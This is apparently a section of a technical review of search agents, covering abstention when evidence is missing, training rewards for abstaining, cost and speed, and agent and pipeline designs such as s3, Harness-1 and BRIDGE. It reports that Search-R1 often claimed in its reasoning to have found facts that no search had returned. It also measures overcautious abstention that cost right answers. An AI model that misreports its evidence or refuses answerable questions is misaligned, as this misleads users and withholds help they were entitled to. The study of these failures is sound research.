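| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 26% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 40% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 47% | 45% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | under 1% | 94% | 5% |

The Qwen3 models nearly always accepted the message. Haiku abstained on 80.3% of the HotpotQA questions but only 34.2% of the NQ questions. The seventh agent, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, abstained on 7.4% of the NQ questions.

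Search-R1 searched more after the failure message, averaging 4.6 searches on NQ instead of 2.9, and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong attempts, it claimed in its reasoning to have found something that no search had returned. In one case it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius" after four searches that returned only the failure message. Its exact-match training never rewarded "unknown", but it also kept its original prompt, while the other agents were instructed to answer "unknown" if they couldn't answer. When the failure message included a suggestion to answer "unknown", Search-R1 abstained in 4% to 5% of attempts.

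Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 relied on memory. On average, they were right in 39% of attempts and wrong in slightly more. The automatic scoring probably overstates the errors, because it marks some correct answers wrong when their wording differs from the reference answer. Answering from memory can be useful for public facts on Wikipedia, but it doesn't protect users from wrong answers about a company's private files.

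Telling these two models in the system prompt to answer "unknown" when they had no supporting evidence had more effect than the tool's message, and raised their average abstention rate to 17.3%. But most of Opus's new abstentions replaced right answers. Its rate of right answers from memory fell from 41% to 26%, while its rate of wrong answers fell only from 51% to 47%.

The wording of the tool's message also affected how often the agents abstained. Across the two Qwen3 models and Haiku, they abstained in 79.4% of attempts when the tool returned an empty list of results, 83.7% when it returned the explanation, and 92.5% when the explanation came with a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown". When the tool returned the usual passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant, the agents abstained in only 29.2% of attempts, only slightly more than the 24.4% without a warning.

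In this experiment, the researchers removed the evidence themselves, so the tool could be told which questions had none. A real tool has to detect missing evidence itself. For Qwen3-8B, a quick check based on BM25 scores detected only 16% of the unanswerable NQ questions and 37% of those from HotpotQA. A language model used as a judge detected 61% and 71%, but it also wrongly flagged 28% of the answerable NQ questions and about a third of those from HotpotQA.

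Better detectors may narrow this gap. Chen and colleagues built RINSE, which checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates them sufficient as a whole. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, RINSE ranked the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds per question. Ranking two sets is easier than judging one on its own, so this result doesn't show how often a search tool using RINSE would wrongly report that its search had failed.

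### Fewer premature answers

Results from the SeekBench benchmark appear to contradict these findings. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) used it to examine 28,493 attempts by search agents on the seven usual question sets. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether each set of search results was clear and sufficient. They counted an attempt as overconfident if the agent answered without ever receiving clear and sufficient results, and as overcautious if it received such results but never answered.

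| Agent | Overconfident | Overcautious |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| The same model with worked examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Four trained agents together | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Search-R1 alone | 22.6% | 18.7% |

By this measure, training made agents much less overconfident, and Search-R1 was the least overconfident. This result differs from those of the other tests mainly because of the choice of questions. Shao and colleagues removed questions they considered ambiguous or unanswerable, so an agent could usually avoid overconfidence by continuing to search. When researchers delete the evidence, further searching can't help, and the agent has to abstain to avoid a wrong answer. A trained agent can therefore be better at waiting for evidence but still guess when there is none.

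SeekBench also doesn't require an agent to abstain explicitly, so an agent that searches until it runs out of turns without answering can't count as overconfident. This may account for some of Search-R1's low overconfidence rate, since it often failed to answer even after finding good evidence. Its overall calibration error, which combines overconfidence with this failure to answer, was 0.319, hardly better than the untrained model's 0.329.

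The sufficiency judgements are also lenient on multi-hop questions, because the judge's instructions include the agent's search query but not the original question. If an agent searches for the author of *The Dispossessed*, finds Le Guin's name and then guesses where she studied, it would not count as overconfident, because the results were sufficient for its query. An appendix reports that trained agents answered before reaching sufficient evidence in 76.5% of attempts. That is hard to reconcile with the 35.3% in the table unless the 76.5% covers only attempts that ended in an answer.

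### Training agents to abstain

The most direct remedy is to reward abstention. Zhang, Fan and colleagues tried this in *To Answer or to Abstain* (July 2026) with a method called AWA-RL. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns *r*. Answering then has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds *r*, so *r* = 0.5 sets the same threshold as λ = 1.

A fixed reward treats easy and hard questions alike. AWA-RL instead estimates *p*, the share of attempts in which an ordinary trained agent answers the question correctly, and starts from

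r = 1 − p^γ.

The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value encourages the agent to answer. With γ = 0.2, the agent earns 0.02 for abstaining on a question that the ordinary agent answers 90% of the time, 0.21 on one it answers 30% of the time, and 0.45 on one it answers 5% of the time. During training, the software lowers the reward if the agent abstains more than expected and raises it if the agent abstains less.

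Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate 5,000 searches by a stronger model, then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Precision is the share of answered questions that the agent got right.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
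| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

AWA-RL left almost a fifth of the questions unanswered. For every 1,000 questions, it avoided 157 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. Training with the fixed reward avoided about as many wrong answers but lost 64 right ones. Zhang and colleagues highlight the γ that gave the best balance in their tests, so a new application might do somewhat worse.

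The effect of rewarding abstention depends heavily on the starting model. Without the imitation stage, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining made the agent abstain on 99.9% of questions. GRPO's division by the standard deviation plausibly contributes. In a group with no right answers, it makes a reward of 0.05 produce the same advantages as a reward of 0.9, and a model that can't yet search well produces many such groups. AWA-RL avoided this collapse from the same starting point, but it abstained on 24.6% of questions and lowered the share of right answers from 49.3% to 45.9%.

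A later test by Yang and colleagues casts doubt on how well the training generalises. On one of their two sets of questions with deleted evidence, the published AWA-RL model never explicitly abstained. In 59.6% of attempts it requested a fifth search when the limit was four, and in 26.8% it guessed wrongly. When the limit was doubled, it did abstain, but in less than 1% of attempts. However, the model abstained on only about 1% or less of ordinary questions too, far below the rate that Zhang and colleagues reported. Differences in the setup may therefore have suppressed its abstentions, so the result doesn't show that the method itself fails.

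Chen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that training based on whether answers are right or wrong teaches a model which questions it can answer, regardless of the passages in the prompt. AWA-RL is open to this criticism because its reward depends on the agent's past success. An agent that remembers that Le Guin went to Radcliffe would learn to answer questions about it even if her biography were missing from the corpus.

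EchoSpec addresses this more directly by deleting the evidence for some training questions and rewarding the agent for abstaining on them. The Llama-3.1-8B version abstained on 52.5% of test questions with deleted evidence and 25.0% with the evidence in place, a much larger difference than in the untrained models. With Qwen2.5-7B the rates were 37.6% and 27.8%, so the agent still distinguished poorly between the two cases. On the seven usual question sets, the Qwen agent abstained on about a quarter of the questions. Search-R1 answered 22.1% of those correctly, which roughly indicates how many right answers the Qwen agent missed by abstaining.

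## Cost, speed and designs that combine the two approaches

A search agent usually costs more per question than a pipeline, because it calls the language model again after every search and each call includes everything collected so far. A simple pipeline calls the model once. Both need an index if they search a private collection. Tang and colleagues describe an index as a bet that the time spent building it will later make answers better or cheaper. Building one can take a lot of work. Microsoft's GraphRAG, for example, extracts entities and their relations from the corpus and summarises groups of them before anyone asks a question.

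### Counting the tokens for one question

The figures below are invented, and use the question about where the author of *The Dispossessed* earned a first degree. The instructions and question take up 200 tokens, each search returns three 150-token passages, and the model writes 60 tokens per call.

| Design | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with one search | 1 | 650 | 60 |
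| Agent with two searches | 3 | 2,130 | 180 |
| Agent with four searches | 5 | 6,100 | 300 |

The agent with two searches reads 200 tokens in its first call, 710 in its second and 1,220 in its third. With *n* searches, the total is

200(n + 1) + 510 × n(n + 1)/2,

so it grows roughly with the square of the number of searches. Software that saves the model's computations for earlier text avoids most of this repetition. The agent with two searches then has only 1,100 new tokens to process, which are the instructions, the question and six passages.

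A trained agent has the same costs per question as a prompted one, plus the cost of training. *BRIDGE* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for 250 steps, with 512 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, or about 1.02 million rollouts in total. If each were as short as the two-search example, the model would write 184 million tokens in training, about as many as it would later write to answer a million questions. Training on the live web also incurs search fees, which simulated search largely avoids.

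Writing text also takes most of an agent's time. *LatentRAG* (2026) traces the delay mainly to the thoughts and queries that the agent writes between searches. It replaces much of this writing with latent reasoning, in which the model works with internal vectors instead of words. Accuracy was comparable to Search-R1's, and answers took about as long as in a one-search pipeline. A hard budget is a simpler control. The test software in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) shows the model how many searches and tokens remain and restricts its tool calls accordingly.

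### An improved pipeline against a prompted agent

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, January 2026) compared a pipeline with several extra stages to an agent that could search or answer. The comparison used NQ, the financial questions of FiQA, the factual claims of FEVER, and CQADupStack-English, where the task is to find earlier forum posts on the same grammar problem.

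The pipeline compared each query with examples to decide whether to search. It then rewrote the query with HyDE and reranked the top 20 results. The agent made these decisions itself, in at most three turns. The table gives scores out of 100. F1 here is lower when a system misses needed searches or makes unnecessary ones, and NDCG@10 is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten.

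| Stage | Test | Pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | F1, FiQA | 95.7 | **98.8** |
| Deciding whether to search | F1, grammar forum | 96.6 | **99.8** |
| Deciding whether to search | F1, FEVER | **87.9** | 64.6 |
| Rewriting the query | NDCG@10, all four sets | 52.8 | **55.6** |
| Refining the results | NDCG@10, FiQA and grammar forum | **49.5** | 43.9 |
| Answering, with Qwen3-32B | Judged correct, FiQA | **95.5** | 91.8 |

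On FEVER, the agent searched for only 49.3% of the claims that needed a search and skipped the rest. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute this low recall to unnecessary searches, but unnecessary searches don't lower recall.

The agent's advantage in rewriting came mostly from NQ, where it led by 7.8 points. It could search again but did so for only about 10% of queries, and 53% of the documents it then retrieved were the same as before. This may be partly due to its prompt, which discouraged repeated actions and included an instruction to answer once it had relevant documents. Reranking was more effective and took at most 2% of the pipeline's time. For final answers on FiQA, the pipeline led by about 3 to 4 points with models of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, but the agent led by 7 points with a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

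The study reports that the agent costs up to 3.6 times as much, but that figure is the average ratio of input tokens on the grammar forum. The agent took 1.4 times as long there and wrote 1.8 times as many tokens, so its bill would be 1.8 to 3.6 times as high, depending on the prices of input and output tokens. On FiQA, the ratios were 2.7 for input, 1.7 for output and 1.5 for time.

The comparison used a prompted agent without training it to search through reinforcement learning, so the results don't show what such training would add. The tests also required little repeated searching, since queries in three of the four sets had fewer than 1.5 relevant documents on average.

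### Sending only hard questions to the loop

An older design, *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024), uses a small trained classifier to predict whether the language model can answer a question alone, needs one search, or needs several. To create the training labels, Jeong, Baek and colleagues ran all three methods on each question and chose the simplest one that gave the right answer. If all three failed, they labelled questions from single-hop datasets as needing one search and those from multi-hop datasets as needing several.

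| Method | Time per question | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.35 seconds | 9% |
| One search | 3.08 seconds | 53% |
| Several searches | 27.18 seconds | 38% |

These figures, from Jeong and colleagues, give an average of about 12 seconds per question, compared with 27 if every question went through the loop. Sending an easy question to the loop wastes about 24 seconds, but sending a two-hop question to a single search may produce a wrong answer. Tang and colleagues point out that the router chooses a method before any evidence is retrieved, and nothing in the output shows when it chose the wrong one. The classifier's training labels also favour answering from memory. If the model recalls that Le Guin went to Radcliffe, the classifier is trained to treat the question as needing no search.

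Later routers choose among more options. Flare-Aug lets the user set the balance between accuracy and cost, and RAGRouter chooses among several language models. *Cost-Aware Query Routing in RAG* (2026) chooses among preset search configurations by weighing expected quality against delay and token cost. Its test used only 28 queries, too few to establish how much such routing saves. Agents trained to avoid unnecessary searches learn to make a similar decision, but they can also revise it after seeing the first results.

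### s3: training only the searcher

*s3* divides the work between two models. A searcher with 7 billion parameters first searches with the original question. It then writes further queries, selects up to three useful documents per round and decides when to stop. A second model, which stays fixed during training, reads the selected documents and answers the question. This model can be a closed commercial one because *s3* does not require access to its weights.

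Each training step is slow because computing the Gain Beyond RAG reward requires running the answering model. But the searcher needed only about 20 steps and 2,400 questions. Training took 114 minutes on five GPUs, compared with 3,780 minutes for Search-R1.

The design also allows a fairly clean comparison of searchers, because the answering model stays the same. In the table, Claude 3 Haiku answers questions using documents found by different searchers. Each score is the percentage of answers that contain the reference answer or that a language model accepts as correct.

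| Source of the documents | Three single-hop sets | Three multi-hop sets | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search (RAG) | 67.6 | 34.6 | 51.1 |
| Prompted loop (IRCoT, 7B) | 68.4 | 39.6 | 54.0 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 68.2 | **47.4** | 57.8 |
| s3, 7B | **70.7** | 47.0 | **58.9** |

On multi-hop questions, a prompted loop gained 5 points over a single search, and the two trained searchers gained a further 7 to 8. Training therefore improved the documents retrieved as well as the way an agent reads them. On single-hop questions, s3 gained only 3 points over RAG. Part of its advantage may come from the number of documents, since it could pass on up to nine, while the single search used as its reward baseline returns three.

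The search effect is larger here than in *CO-GRAFT*, where passages from trained agents raised untrained models' scores by at most 3 points. *CO-GRAFT* measured exact match, which can miss gains when an untrained model answers in full sentences. With Haiku, s3 led RAG by almost 8 points under the looser scoring but scored 10.2% on exact match, against 10.4% for RAG. The same problem may explain why s3 scored no better than RAG when Xiao and colleagues retested it with exact match (29.7% against 30.4% with 7B models).

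The searcher also worked on medical questions without medical training. With a corpus of Wikipedia, medical abstracts and textbooks, s3 averaged 76.6% on five medical question sets, compared with 74.6% for RAG. The average fell to 71.8% with documents retrieved by Search-R1, which suggests that some of its learned search behaviour did not suit the new corpus.

s3 freezes the answering model, so training cannot teach it to ignore the passages it receives. Selecting documents also cuts the text that the answering model reads by a factor of 2.6 to 4.2. But s3 still needs several model calls per question, and it depends on an answering model that can use better evidence. Its training also does not prepare the answering model to reject a convincing false document that gets through the selection.

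### Harness-1: keeping the agent's notes outside the model

Long searches create a different problem, because the agent has to find what matters in a growing record of queries and results. *Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) moves this record-keeping into the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools. The harness stores the full text of every retrieved document but shows the model only a short summary, which lists candidate documents, earlier searches, checked claims, and names or dates that occur in several documents.

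The model decides what to search for, which documents to keep, which claims to check and when to stop. It can reopen a stored document without searching again. The harness shortens each search result to the four sentences that best match the query, removes near-duplicates, and limits the final selection to 30 documents. A separate model then answers from that selection.

Jiang and colleagues started with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and used 899 examples from GPT-5.4 to teach it to use the tools. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions about company filings, using about 82,000 rollouts of up to 40 turns each. At first, an agent could do well by issuing many searches and neglecting the other tools. A bonus for using a variety of tools raised the recall of the final selection during training from about 53% to 60%.

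The next table shows the share of relevant documents in the final selection, averaged over eight benchmarks covering the web, finance, patents and multi-hop questions.

| Searcher | Recall |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 26.2% |
| Search-R1, 32B | 28.9% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% |
| Harness-1, 20B | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | **76.4%** |

Search-R1's score partly reflects how it was tested. Its software doesn't select a set of 30 documents, so the researchers had to create one by reranking.

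Most of Harness-1's improvement seems to come from training the model to use the harness. Giving the same language model the new harness instead of an earlier one raised recall by only about 4 points. Turning off all the new features in the trained system lowered recall on 100 hard browsing questions by about 7 points (12.2% in relative terms), but the model hadn't trained without those features, so this test probably overstates their value.

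Harness-1's skills carried over to the four benchmarks kept out of its training. Jiang and colleagues say its gains were greatest on those benchmarks, but that depends on the competitor. Harness-1 beat Context-1, an earlier agent of the same size, by an average of 17.0 points on the held-out benchmarks and 7.9 on the others. Its lead over Tongyi DeepResearch, the strongest open competitor, was 6.2 points on the held-out benchmarks and 16.6 on the others.

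Harness-1 reduces forgotten evidence, repeated results and prompt growth, but not the number of model calls. It sometimes finds the right document and then drops it from the final selection. The study doesn't cover abstention or hostile web pages. Removing near-duplicates could stop exact copies of a false claim from filling the results, but differently worded copies would probably remain. The claim-checking tool compares claims with the retrieved documents, so it can't detect an error that those documents share.

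### BRIDGE: training the retriever with the agent

When a good query returns poor passages, ordinary agent training penalises the query and leaves the retriever unchanged. BRIDGE, a method from Xiao and colleagues, trains both the agent and the retriever. It updates only the part of the retriever that turns queries into vectors, so the stored document vectors remain valid without re-indexing the corpus.

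At each search, the retriever's scores become probabilities for a set of candidate documents. The training then minimises

L = −log Σ ρ(d) · P(correct answer | d),

where ρ(d) is the retriever's probability for document *d*, and the second factor is the probability that the language model would write the reference answer after reading it.

Suppose the retriever gives a passage about teaching *The Dispossessed* a probability of 0.6 and Le Guin's biography 0.4. The model would write "Radcliffe College" with probability 0.05 after reading the first passage and 0.80 after reading the second. Multiplying the two probabilities for each passage gives 0.03 and 0.32, so the biography receives 0.32/0.35 = 91% of the credit. Because this is well above the 40% the retriever gave it, the update moves the query vector towards the biography.

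L still provides a training signal when every rollout fails. At step 100 of one run, 85% of the searches that Xiao and colleagues examined had a GRPO advantage of zero, so the retriever could learn nothing from the answer reward on those searches. BRIDGE combines the two signals, weighting the answer reward at 0.8 and L at 0.2. It updates the retriever, then trains the agent on the same rollouts.

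*Agentic-R* (2026) introduces a method of the same name that alternates between training the agent and the retriever. VT-Search is an agent trained with a fixed retriever. The training data were NQ and HotpotQA, and the tests were the usual seven question sets. All scores are average exact match.

| System | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One-search RAG | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 33.6% | 43.1% |
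| *Agentic-R* | 31.9% | 45.0% |
| VT-Search | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| BRIDGE | **41.5%** | **48.2%** |

BRIDGE's 7B score is slightly higher than the 48.0% of ISA-Distill, which improves only the agent's training. The larger gain with the 3B model suggests that a better retriever helps weaker agents more. *CoSearch* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent together with the component that ranks documents, and also reports strong results.

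Training the retriever was a better use of computing time than running more rollouts. With the 3B base model, doubling VT-Search's rollouts raised its multi-hop average from 21.7% to 23.3% and increased its training time from 38 to 82 hours. BRIDGE, which trains the retriever, reached 31.3% in 79 hours.

The reason BRIDGE works so well is less clear. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the retriever should adapt before the agent. But when they trained both together and gave the retriever only one of the two signals, the average rose by less than a point over VT-Search. With both signals, it rose by 5.6 points. The combination of signals therefore seems to matter at least as much as the order of training, but such a large combined effect needs replication.

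BRIDGE can't train a commercial search engine, because it needs access to the retriever. It also doesn't eliminate errors in reading the retrieved passages. In one training example, the agent had to name the father of the performer of *Je dis aime*. It identified the performer as Matthieu Chedid and retrieved passages that gave his father's name as Louis Chedid, but it answered "Jacques Dutronc", a name from a distracting passage in the first search.

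### When a fixed pipeline is the better choice

An agent is worth using if the value of its additional right answers exceeds its additional cost:

v × (gain in accuracy) > extra cost per question + training cost / number of questions.

Here *v* is the value of one more right answer. s3's gains with Haiku, about 12.4 points on multi-hop questions and 3.1 on single-hop ones, allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. Suppose the agent reads 3.3 times as many tokens as the pipeline, as in the two-search example, and 10% of users' questions are multi-hop. Using the agent for every question would add about 40 right answers per 1,000 questions, and each would cost as much as nearly 60 pipeline runs, excluding training. If half the questions were multi-hop, each additional right answer would cost about 30 runs. With 10% multi-hop questions, a perfect router that sent only those to the agent would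 reduce the cost to about 19 runs, but would lose the small gains on single-hop questions.

A pipeline is therefore the better choice when one document usually answers the question, or when users can't wait for several model calls. It also suits multi-hop questions that always need the same sequence of searches. If every question asks for a product's supplier and then for that supplier's address, a designer can program both searches, so the model doesn't have to learn when to make them. Training an agent may also not be worth the cost if there are few questions to answer.

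Replacing the retriever may also be cheaper than training an agent. In Xiao and colleagues' medical tests with Qwen2.5-7B, plain RAG averaged 59.1% accuracy and MedRAG, which uses a retriever made for medical texts, averaged 68.6%. The trained agents VT-Search and BRIDGE averaged 69.1% and 70.7%. MedRAG closed most of the gap between plain RAG and the agents without reinforcement learning, though it may differ from plain RAG in more than its retriever. An agent is easier to justify when the second query depends on what the first search finds, the sequence of searches varies from question to question, and a right answer is worth several times the cost of a pipeline run.
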